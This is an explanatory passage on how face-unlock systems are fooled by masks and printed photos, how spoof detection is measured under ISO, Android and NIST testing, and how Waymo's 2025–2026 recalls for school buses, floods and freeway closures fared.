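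Apple later had to make a similar repair. MITRE's *CVE-2023-41069* (2024) describes another 3D model that could pass Face ID on software older than iOS 17. Positive Technologies' *Zhice Yang* credits the discovery to a researcher at ShanghaiTech University.

Neither entry describes the three-dimensional models, so the entries do not confirm Bkav's mask or its theory about half-real faces. They do make Bkav's basic claim more believable than it was in 2017, because Apple has twice acknowledged that a three-dimensional fake could get past a network built to stop such fakes. The second fix also suggests that improving the network against one model did not protect it against all the others. Sophos observed that without details of the 2021 flaw, nobody outside Apple can judge how reliable the attack was or how easily someone could adapt it to the corrected version.

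### Searching instead of guessing

Apple's figure of one in a million describes strangers picking up a phone by chance. At that rate, about 690,000 different people would have to try before the chance that one of them got in reached even 50%:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^690,000 ≈ 0.5

Cult of Mac's *Hackers claim they fooled Face ID with cheap mask* reports that Bkav said it got in with its fifth mask. The two numbers are consistent because Bkav started with a scan of the right face rather than trying faces at random, which made the matching network much more likely to accept the result. Bkav also used each failure to decide what to change. For instance, when the nose made by the artist did not work well enough, Bkav's team altered it themselves and tried again.

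An attacker who finds a mask that works can reuse it and tell others how to make it. The useful measure of Face ID's resistance to masks is therefore how hard it is to find one that works, not how often strangers can unlock the phone.

On that measure, Face ID did fairly well. By Bkav's own account, the first mask took specialists several days, a detailed scan of a cooperative person and repeated access to a phone with that person's face enrolled. A thief would have five attempts. If a mask worked one time in ten and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a mask with the wrong proportions will probably fail all five times. The five-attempt limit therefore works best against an attacker who still has to experiment. It offers less protection if the attacker has already perfected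 the mask elsewhere, as appears to have happened in the video of 27 November.

### A class of input and its members

Apple had anticipated masks and had both examples of them and a network designed to catch them. If Bkav was right, though, those examples didn't include its kind of mask. Masks vary without limit, so a developer can plan for all of them in principle but collect only a few kinds. How the network responds to the rest depends on how well it generalises, which its makers can estimate only by testing it on masks unlike those it learned from.

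Carmakers had planned for pedestrians, but the reflective strips in the IIHS experiment exposed a similar gap. However, nobody was redesigning the strips each time a car stopped. When face-recognition makers close one gap, attackers have a reason to look for another, so the makers have to keep testing after release, with people who try to invent new fakes.

The passcode doesn't help much once a mask works, because the phone asks for it after rejecting a face, and it doesn't reject a successful mask. To guard against a false accept, the owner or an app has to require something besides the face before any loss occurs. Bkav recommended a passcode for sensitive data and business transactions, much as Apple had already recommended one to people worried that a twin could unlock their phone.

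## How face recognition is tested against photographs, new spoofs and medical masks

Bkav needed a detailed scan, a sculpted nose and several days of work to make its first mask for Face ID, but many phones on sale in 2026 can be unlocked with a printed photograph of the owner.

The British consumer organisation Which? sends new phones to a laboratory, where testers register a face and then show the phone a printed picture of it. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that the picture fooled 133 of the 208 phones tested since October 2022, or 64%. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. The fall from 2024 to 2025 was nine percentage points, which Speight describes in relative terms as a 13% improvement. If the laboratory tested about 60 phones a year, a difference of that size could easily come from the particular models Which?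 chose.

The attack takes little skill. According to Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, testers in an earlier round used a standard office printer and plain paper, and 19 of 48 phones failed.

The Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found much the same. Its *Steeds meer telefoons met falende gezichtsherkenning* (July 2026) reports that a photo fooled 92 of the 133 phones still on sale that it had tested since June 2023. Expensive phones failed too, including Samsung's €1,250 S25 Ultra. Apple and Google were the only makers whose phones all passed.

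That is 69%, which TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) compares with 43% three years earlier. The two figures have different bases, because the older one covers 26 failures among all 60 phones tested since August 2022, according to Consumentenbond's *Gezichtsherkenning telefoons makkelijk te omzeilen* (2023). Three weeks before the July announcement, Consumentenbond's *Gezichtsherkenning vaak niet veilig* (2026) put the failure rate for tested phones then on sale at 53%, and the difference from 69% is unexplained. The trend is therefore uncertain, but more than half of the phones failed on either 2026 figure.

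Consumentenbond had unlocked 42 of 110 phones with a photo by January 2019, according to The Star's *its easy to outsmart smartphones on facial recognition test finds* (2019).

### Why a sheet of paper works

An ordinary front camera records the colour and brightness of each point in a scene, and a decent print reproduces roughly the same pattern as the face. The matching software has to tolerate changes in lighting, hairstyle and expression, so it also tolerates the small differences between a face and a print. In a sense the software gives the right answer, because the picture does show the owner, but these phones lack an effective second check on whether the camera is pointing at a person.

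Depth sensing, as in Face ID, provides that check with little extra work, because a sheet of paper doesn't have the shape of a face, even when it is bent.

A camera without a depth sensor can also pick up some clues that distinguish a face from a print. As a phone moves closer to a real face, the nose grows slightly faster in the picture than the ears because it is nearer the lens, whereas everything in a print grows at the same rate. Paper and skin reflect light differently too. Software can learn to use such clues, and Speight notes that Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 pass with a system that applies machine learning to flat images. Samsung's S26 phones also passed, after the S25 range had failed. Many phones are easy to fool because they lack a depth sensor, but makers can do much better without one, as Google did with the Pixels.

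### What the makers reply

Few of the makers dispute the result. Honor told Which? that flat-image systems have technical limits that leave them open to photos, videos and silicone masks, and that it offers face unlock for convenience. Motorola said much the same, and that its phones require a code after a restart or four idle hours. OnePlus pointed to a statement that users must read before turning the feature on. Fairphone noted that Android blocks its face unlock from financial apps. Nothing and Oppo did not comment. In the earlier round, Nokia said its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem, which suggests the result depends a good deal on how the tester prints and holds the photo.

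The block on financial apps limits what a thief can do after a false accept. But the lock screen also protects the owner's email, which a thief can use to reset the passwords of other accounts. A warning during setup protects only those who read it and choose another lock. Which? counted 27 Motorola and OnePlus models that could be fooled and were released without an adequate warning, while Xiaomi gave a clear warning on 26 of its vulnerable handsets.

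Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, argues that a phone should have good face recognition or none at all. That may be too strict, because a weak lock is better than none for people who would otherwise leave their phones unlocked. Her position is easier to defend for a €1,250 phone that also has a fingerprint reader.

Even Apple has accepted a weaker form of face unlock for its folding iPhone Duo, which has no depth camera. In November 2026, a test version of iOS 27.3 added an option to unlock the phone with its ordinary front camera. According to Engadget's *The iPhone Duo gets face unlock with the latest iOS 27 beta*, the option opens only the lock screen and switches off after 45 minutes without use, and payments and passwords still require a fingerprint. Apple warns during setup that this option is less secure than Face ID or Touch ID.

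It is unclear whether a photo can fool the iPhone Duo's face unlock. In a single informal test by Engadget, a photo did not unlock the phone. T3's *Apple adding face unlock to iPhone Duo at last* says that the feature "will unlock through a static 2D shot", which may only mean that the camera takes a flat picture. Apple warns of "sophisticated spoofing attacks" and of people who look like the owner. It also told Gizmodo that the feature is about as accurate as Touch ID, at 1 in 50,000 (quoted in Olma, 2026, *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID*). That figure presumably describes random strangers, as Apple's figure for Touch ID does, in which case it doesn't help predict whether a photo would unlock the phone.

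### Error rates for attacks

Google (2018) made the same point about false-accept and false-reject rates in general. Testers therefore measure attacks separately, and the international standard for doing so is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually cited by its number, 30107-3. It covers the component that decides whether the sensor has a real person in front of it, and defines two error rates:

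- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the component passes as real. If it passes 12 of 200 photographs, its APCER for photographs is 6%.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of real people that it flags as attacks. If it flags 30 of 1,000 real users, its BPCER is 3%.

As with false accepts and false rejects, lowering one rate raises the other, so neither means much alone.

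A whole phone can also reject a spoof because the face doesn't match. Android's testers measure the *spoof acceptance rate*, which is how often a spoof passes both checks and unlocks the phone.

According to ISO/IEC, these rates are harder to interpret than those for ordinary matching. If a laboratory measures false accepts on a large, representative group of people, a second such group should give nearly the same result, but no set of attacks is representative in this way. For fingerprints alone, ISO/IEC estimates that varying the material, thickness, moisture and other properties would produce tens of thousands of types of fake. Even if a laboratory tested them all, its error rates would not apply to fakes made from a new material.

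### The tenth attack

For the same reason, laboratories report results for each type of attack. The standard gives an example with ten types, which can be worked through with 100 attempts of each, or 1,000 in all:

| | Detected, types 1 to 9 | Detected, type 10 | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| System 2 | 765 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 85% |

System 1 has the better average, and against an attacker who picks a type at random it is indeed the better system, with a 10% chance of being fooled compared with 15%. But attackers read the news. Once one of them discovers the tenth type and describes it publicly, System 1 fails every time. System 2 still resists each attempt with 85% probability, although even that is poor protection for a phone that allows five tries:

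1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 0.56

This assumes that the tries are independent, which favors the attacker. The standard adds that System 1 would be the better choice if something else could keep the tenth type away, such as a guard beside the camera at a border gate, but a stolen phone has no such guard.

### Android's three classes

Android's rules for phone makers include both kinds of limit. Android sorts each biometric lock into one of three classes, according to how often spoofs succeed and how well the phone protects the data from tampering. These were the limits on spoof acceptance as of July 2024:

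| Class | All attack types together | Level A types | Level B types | Any single type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 0–7% | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Up to 40% |
| 2 (weak) | 7–20% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% |
| 1 (convenience) | 20–30% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% | Up to 40% |

The levels presumably reflect difficulty, with the easier attacks in Level A. All three classes have the same limit on random false accepts, 1 in 50,000, so a phone may meet that limit even if a photo can fool it.

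The last column limits how often a lock can accept any single type of attack. Suppose a lock stops nine types completely and accepts the tenth 60% of the time. Its average is 6%, low enough for Class 3, but it breaks the 40% limit. If it accepted the tenth type 40% of the time, its average would be 4%, and it could still be Class 3 as long as the tenth type was in Level B and that level included at least one other type. An attacker using the tenth type would then get in 92% of the time with five independent tries. Android strongly recommends keeping every type below 7% for Class 3, but does not require it.

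Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics think even 7% is too lenient and want something closer to 1%. With five independent tries, an attacker has a 30% chance of success at a 7% rate and about a 5% chance at a 1% rate. The critics' figure seems more reasonable for a lock that can authorise payments.

Biometric Update's *Apple adds limited facial unlock to foldable iPhone without Face ID* places recent Pixels in Class 3 and face unlock on Samsung's Galaxy phones in Class 2. Which? suspected that the phones it had fooled belonged in Class 1, and Nokia and Fairphone have said that theirs do. Some of these phones may not meet even the Class 1 standard, because Which? describes its photos as working "easily and repeatedly", and a photo that works more than four times in ten exceeds the limit for any class. This is only a suspicion, since Which?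 has not published success rates for each phone.

Android's test procedure is well suited to attacks like Bkav's mask, which worked only at particular angles. The tester first looks for the phone's weakest point, by moving the fake up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees and noting where the phone unlocks. The tester then uses the best position for the measurement itself, with at least ten people's faces and at least ten attempts on each. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the numbers of successful unlocks for each of E faces, and U is the number of attempts per face, then:

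spoof acceptance rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (E × U)

The minimum of 100 attempts is small. Even if all 100 failed, the true success rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and repeated attempts on the same ten faces are not really independent.

### What 82 spoof detectors missed

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a larger comparison of spoof detectors, described in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). NIST tested 82 programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of real faces. The programs received only ordinary flat images, as the software in a cheap phone does. NIST tested separately for impersonation, in which the attacker wants to pass as somebody else, and evasion, in which the attacker only wants to avoid recognition.

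The table lists the best result any program achieved for each kind of impersonation attack. NIST named only the kinds that several developers' programs could detect well.

| Attack | Images | Attacks missed when the program wrongly flags 1% of real faces | Real faces wrongly flagged when it misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its frame and the hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
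| The same, zoomed in to hide frame and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Type 7 (unnamed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (unnamed) | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (unnamed) | 619 | 13% | 20% |

The photograph results make it harder to excuse the phones that failed in the consumer tests. By 2023, several companies had software that could detect a printed photo from a single flat image with very few errors. NIST ran the programs on stored images using powerful servers, so a cheap phone with a fraction of a second to check a face might do worse. Still, the Pixels' performance suggests the method can work on a phone.

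When NIST zoomed in until the edge of the paper and the hands holding it were out of view, every program made more errors, some many more. Those programs had probably learned to look for hands and borders as well as for signs of a print in the face itself. A thief can hide both by holding the photo close to the camera, and a developer who tested only on uncropped pictures would miss this weakness.

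None of the 207 silicone-mask images was missed, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, or higher if the images show only a few different masks. Even so, an elaborate fake is evidently not always harder to detect than a simple one.

The table overstates how well any single program performs, because each row shows the best result from 82 programs and the best program changes from row to row. In NIST's summary, Mei Ngan noted that some programs could detect two or three kinds of attack, but none could detect all nine. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate programs gave better results than the best single program on every kind of impersonation attack. This could be because a fake that gets a low score from one program may get a high score from another.

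### Testing on attacks left out of training

NIST originally meant to keep all its attack types secret so that developers would aim for broad protection instead of tuning their programs to a known list. But all the types were already public knowledge, and developers could have trained on any of them. A low miss rate on one type therefore shows that a program can detect that type, but not how well it would detect a new one.

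Researchers approximate a new attack by withholding an old one. They take a collection with several types of fake, train the detector on real faces and all the types but one, and then test it on the type they left out. They repeat the process until each type has had its turn. The error on a withheld type, compared with the error when the detector has trained on it, is a measure of how much the detector depends on having met that attack before. If a detector missed 1% of silicone masks after training on some and 20% after training on none, the 1% would be a poor guide to the next kind of mask. (Those two figures are invented.)

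The researchers must also choose the threshold without looking at scores for the withheld attack type. Otherwise, they are using information that nobody would have about a new attack, and the test will overstate how well the system detects one.

Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues used this method in *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019), with a collection of 13 types of fake. On average, their detector missed about 17% of attacks of the withheld type and rejected about 17% of real faces. The miss rate again varied widely between types. The detector missed none of the printed photographs, despite training without any, but missed 59% of transparent masks and 73% of faces disguised with heavy make-up.

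A likely reason is that printed photographs closely resemble some of the other types, such as pictures on a screen and paper masks. A transparent mask leaves the real face visible, and make-up sits on real skin. Bkav had offered a similar explanation for its mask. Later detectors have lower average errors on this collection, but an average over withheld types is weak evidence of how well a detector will handle the next new attack.

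The method can also withhold only types of fake that somebody has already thought of and collected, and better detectors cannot remove this limit. An attacker may deliberately look for a fake unlike any of them. Android's testing page says that its procedure covers copies of the owner's face and leaves out other attacks, such as patterns of light that happen to match the stored data. The page says it is "possible and plausible" that researchers will make such an attack work against depth-sensing systems, and that Android will revise the procedure if they do.

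### 2020: half of every face disappears

NIST's evasion tests included protective face masks. A banned card counter might wear a surgical mask to avoid being recognised at a casino, but most people who wore masks in the spring of 2020 were not trying to hide their identity. Within weeks, a large part of the world's population had covered their noses and mouths, and face-recognition software began to reject legitimate users, including people trying to unlock their own phones.

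The spread of mask-wearing in 2020 caused a larger distribution shift than any attacker could produce. People already wore masks before then, particularly in East Asia, so developers could have planned for them, but most had apparently treated a covered mouth as rare enough to leave to the fallback.

NIST published its first study of how medical masks affect face recognition in July 2020. It tested 89 programs that developers had submitted before the pandemic, using about six million photographs. Collecting millions of photos of masked people would have taken too long, so NIST digitally drew masks onto existing photographs, varying their shape, their colour and how much of the nose they covered. Each program compared a masked picture with an unmasked one of the same person, much as a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo.

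The most accurate programs failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people with them. Many otherwise competent programs failed 20% to 50% of the time on masked faces. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors, and black masks caused more than light blue ones.

False accepts stayed about the same or fell slightly, so mask-wearing during the pandemic did not make these systems much less secure. A mask hides features that the system uses to match two pictures, so it tends to lower match scores for both strangers and the owner. At a fixed threshold, the system is then more likely to refuse both, which makes it less convenient for the owner.

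Developers adapted within months. NIST's second study, first published at the end of November 2020, added 65 newer programs, for a total of 152. The best programs now failed on between 2.4% and 5% of masked faces, which NIST compared to the state of the art for unmasked faces in 2017. Some developers had cut their error rates tenfold. Face recognition was improving quickly anyway, which may explain part of the gain, but such a large drop in about half a year suggests that they had worked on masks specifically.

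The second study also compared pairs of pictures in which both people wore masks. With a few exceptions, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common than when the stored picture was unmasked, because two strangers in similar masks look the same across half the face. Someone who registered their masked face on a phone to get around the problem could therefore have made the phone much easier for strangers to unlock.

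Both studies used drawn masks, which do not crease, slip or fog up glasses. The error rates are therefore rough estimates for real masks. The comparison between older and newer programs is probably more reliable, since the drawn masks were equally artificial for both.

### Apple's three changes to Face ID

Apple first made it faster to fall back on the passcode. With iOS 13.5, released in May 2020, the passcode screen appeared promptly when the phone detected a mask, so the owner no longer had to wait for Face ID to fail. The update did not help Face ID recognise people wearing masks, but it was quick to make and added no risk of a false accept.

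In April 2021, iOS 14.5 let an iPhone unlock for a masked face if the owner was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch close to the phone. The watch then tapped the owner's wrist and offered a button to lock the phone again, in case someone else had picked it up. The feature worked only for unlocking, and payments still required the passcode or an uncovered face.

Apple changed the recognition itself in March 2022, two years into the pandemic, when iOS 15.4 gave owners the option to let Face ID rely on the area around the eyes. They set this up by scanning their uncovered face again, which avoids the problem of registering a mask. The option needs an iPhone 12 or later, as NBC Los Angeles' *On new budget iPhone 16e, there's a big change* also mentions, and it does not work with sunglasses, because they cover that area.

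Using less of the face leaves less information to tell people apart, so errors of some kind should be more common. Apple says on its settings screen that Face ID is most accurate when it uses the full face. Yet it puts the chance of a random false accept at less than 1 in 1,000,000 both with and without a mask. Both statements can be true if Apple set a stricter threshold for masked faces and accepted more false rejects. Apple has not published the false-reject rates that would confirm this.

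### Why masks were easier to fix than photographs

Developers had several advantages with medical masks. Masks were so common that real examples were soon plentiful, and simple enough that developers could also draw them onto existing labelled photographs. Masks also didn't change in response to improvements in the software, so a program that learned to recognise people in blue surgical masks in June could still do so in December.

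Printed photographs share most of these advantages, though. They are cheap to produce in any quantity and have hardly changed since 2019, and NIST's results show that good detectors exist. On technical grounds alone, phone makers should have fixed the problem with photographs before the one with masks.

The difference probably has more to do with who notices the error. Owners notice several times a day when their phone refuses a masked face, and they complain. They may never find out that a photograph would unlock it, and a stricter check would reject them more often without any benefit they could notice. Consumer tests change this a little by making the weakness public, and Which? now withholds its recommendation from phones that a photograph can fool if they lack an adequate warning. Phone makers have had little other reason to fix the problem in the fifteen years they have used cheap front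 cameras.

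## School buses, flooded roads and roadworks: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo filed recalls with NHTSA for cars that had passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater or entered closed freeway lanes. When a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus, children and parents see it and cameras sometimes record it, which puts the maker under pressure to fix the fault within weeks. Waymo acted quickly each time, but its cars later made the same mistake or a very similar one.

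A car can fail in such a scene in two ways. In a *recognition failure*, the software does not recognize the scene, such as a closed lane. In a *response failure*, it recognizes the scene but chooses the wrong action. More training images may fix a recognition failure, but they do little for a response failure.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 25E084, December 2025 | 26E026, May 2026 | 26E035, June 2026 |
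| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| What the car perceived | A school bus it had to stop for | Water that might be impassable | No closure in Phoenix; uncertain in the Bay Area |
| What it did | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too soon | Slowed, then drove in | Drove into closed lanes at speed |
| How the fault came to light | Waymo's monitoring and a news report | One empty car in San Antonio | 13 incursions on three dates |
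| Remedy | Software that puts waiting for the bus first | Interim limits on when and where cars drive | Software and better information about closures |
| Did it hold? | Most incidents NHTSA identified came afterwards | Cars entered flooded streets again in May | 11 more incidents in October and November |

### A rule against getting in the way

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm, and other drivers generally have to wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along the other side, passing the extended stop arm and students who were getting off.

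This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had learned of the incident from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo gives its explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the first event it lists, also on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo says it found this event through field monitoring. It may be the Atlanta incident, although NHTSA describes a full stop in that one.

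The fault involved features that keep a Waymo from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. They help when a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. But a car waiting for a school bus to unload children should stay where it is. If the software calculated that the waiting car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, it could move the car out of the way, past the flashing lights.

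The features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It appeared with the release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software began to classify its own car as impeding a priority vehicle in scenes where the car should have waited.

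Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible rule, and the new prediction method may well have been better in general. Engineers who tested either one separately could have missed the fault, because it depended on both, and on a design that let clearing the road take priority over the requirement to wait.

The fix changed that ranking. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out the fix ahead of the normal release, and all affected cars had it by 17 November.

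On 24 November, in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defects office whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo was already repairing the software by then, but it did not decide to file a recall until 2 December. The regulator's questions may have helped prompt the recall, which put the repair on the public record.

### Whether the school bus fix worked

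By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. It told NHTSA that five more incidents occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, since it took 12 days to roll out. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

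On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) says the public version of the document does not show the total number of incidents, and stresses that the query is not a finding against Waymo.

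A majority after the fix proves that cars went on passing school buses, but it does not prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the following year contained perhaps 38 weeks of school. Suppose there were four incidents a week before the update and one a week afterwards:

before: 9 × 4 = 36

after: 38 × 1 = 38

In this example, whose rates are invented, the weekly rate would have fallen by 75%, but most of the incidents would still have come after the fix. To judge the remedy properly, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. It asked Waymo for that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall.

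The Straits Times reported that Waymo, in reply to the query, said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault in about seven weeks of autumn 2025, so receiving none in the school weeks between March and November suggests a real decline, provided that police and school districts were still issuing citations as readily. But the reply also implies that citations continued for up to four months after the remedy. If later updates brought the improvement, Waymo's cars may now perform well even though the recall remedy was inadequate.

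NHTSA's request also covers more than Waymo's recall. The recall covers cars that moved off because of one conflict in the software. The request covers any case in which a Waymo passes a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause, and some cases in which the bus is only preparing to load. NHTSA also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses, and what criteria its remote assistants use to let a car proceed past one. A car could fail at either of those steps even if Waymo had completely removed the software conflict, so NHTSA could be right to doubt that the fix was enough.

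The NTSB is separately investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reported that Waymo said it would answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome further discussion of how recall procedures should work for software that changes over time. There is a case for revising the procedures, because several software releases may follow a remedy within a year. But the formal 2025 record, which gave the cause and completion date, allowed NHTSA to compare incidents before and after the fix.

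### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that the road was in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was hurt.

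Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank, so there is no public explanation of why the car kept going. One plausible reason is that a car can't tell how deep water is from its surface. A car that stopped for every large puddle would block traffic, and on a fast road another driver might run into it. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise when the depth is unclear, but only if the car uses the extra time to gather more information or to stop before the water's edge, since it can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

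Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude conditions with a higher risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. A spokesperson told ABC7 News that the measures included limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain. These changes made the cars less likely to encounter flooded roads but did not improve how the software responded to water.

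This kind of remedy depends on knowing where and when water will collect, so a map of flood-prone roads and a weather forecast would not keep a car away from a burst water main on a dry day. They may not have been enough in bad weather either. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Either the new limits failed, or these were lower-speed streets that the limits did not cover.

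Waymo said in May that it was developing a final remedy. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. Waymo appears not to have issued a final remedy by the end of November 2026.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The software had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced fixes, including better awareness of closures.

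On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from an adjacent lane into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone.

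Because of the "and/or", it is unclear how many of the seven cars failed in each way, and Waymo does not name the other hazards. Cones may be difficult for software because each one is a small object to steer around, and the gap between two can be wide enough for a car. Software could detect every cone correctly and still not recognize that the row closes the lane.

Passengers reported some behavior that misreading cones would not explain. Elliot Slade was on his way home in San Francisco in May when his Waymo drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

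The remedy dealt with both stated causes. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better and to give them more weight against other freeway hazards. The software also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone. Waymo improved its information about planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

According to the amended filing with NHTSA, Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* also dates it to July. Waymo may have started with a limited service, but the reports do not explain the difference in dates.

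### Route 101, Interstate 280 and California's restriction

On 5 November 2026 three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were driving slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

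California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the day of the ban but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

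On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. It covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the entire fleet. Rivers reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. As of 30 November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo says these events involved no collisions or injuries and described them as "largely isolated incidents". That is fair relative to all its rides, since the company carries out over half a million trips a week and 11 incidents in 40 days amount to roughly one in 260,000 trips. But most of those trips probably never came near a closed freeway lane. Road crews need to know how often a Waymo that reaches a closure drives into it, and Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly.

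The absence of collisions is also limited evidence. If the 11 incidents were independent, the highest collision rate still compatible with them at the 95% level would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

Even if nearly one in four incursions ended in a collision, a run of 11 without one would not be very surprising. The true risk is probably much lower, because the cars can still brake for a person or a truck in a closed lane. But workers on foot have almost no protection if the braking fails, and the DMV had already seen one repair fall short. The DMV's restriction seems justified even though Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on average.

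The DMV has set no date for lifting the restriction. It first wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on freeways. A Waymo spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that the company was working "diligently and responsibly" with state officials to resume service.

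Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November. If the car set off because its software gave too little weight to a signal it had already received, the mistake resembles Uber's in Tempe.

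### Where recognition ends and response begins

The ramp signs in Phoenix are the clearest recognition failure, because Waymo says the cars did not recognise them. It has not said whether its training data contained too few such signs or the software failed for some other reason. Road closures are so common that Waymo must have expected them, and it already had ways of handling construction zones.

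The school bus case may have involved a prediction error as well as a response failure. The cars slowed or stopped for the bus, so the software had registered something that required it. Before choosing an action, the software also had to predict what the bus would do next, and those predictions had changed in August. A car that correctly identifies a school bus but wrongly predicts that it is about to move has misread part of the scene. The remedy was still sound, because a car that must wait whenever the lights are flashing does not need to predict the bus's movements correctly.

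In the flood case, the software had a warning but did not act on it strongly enough. Better depth estimates would help. Waymo could also require the car to stop whenever it cannot rule out deep water, though that would cause more unnecessary stops. The car would need a safe place to wait and perhaps a remote assistant to check the road, which is harder to arrange at 40 mph than on a side street.

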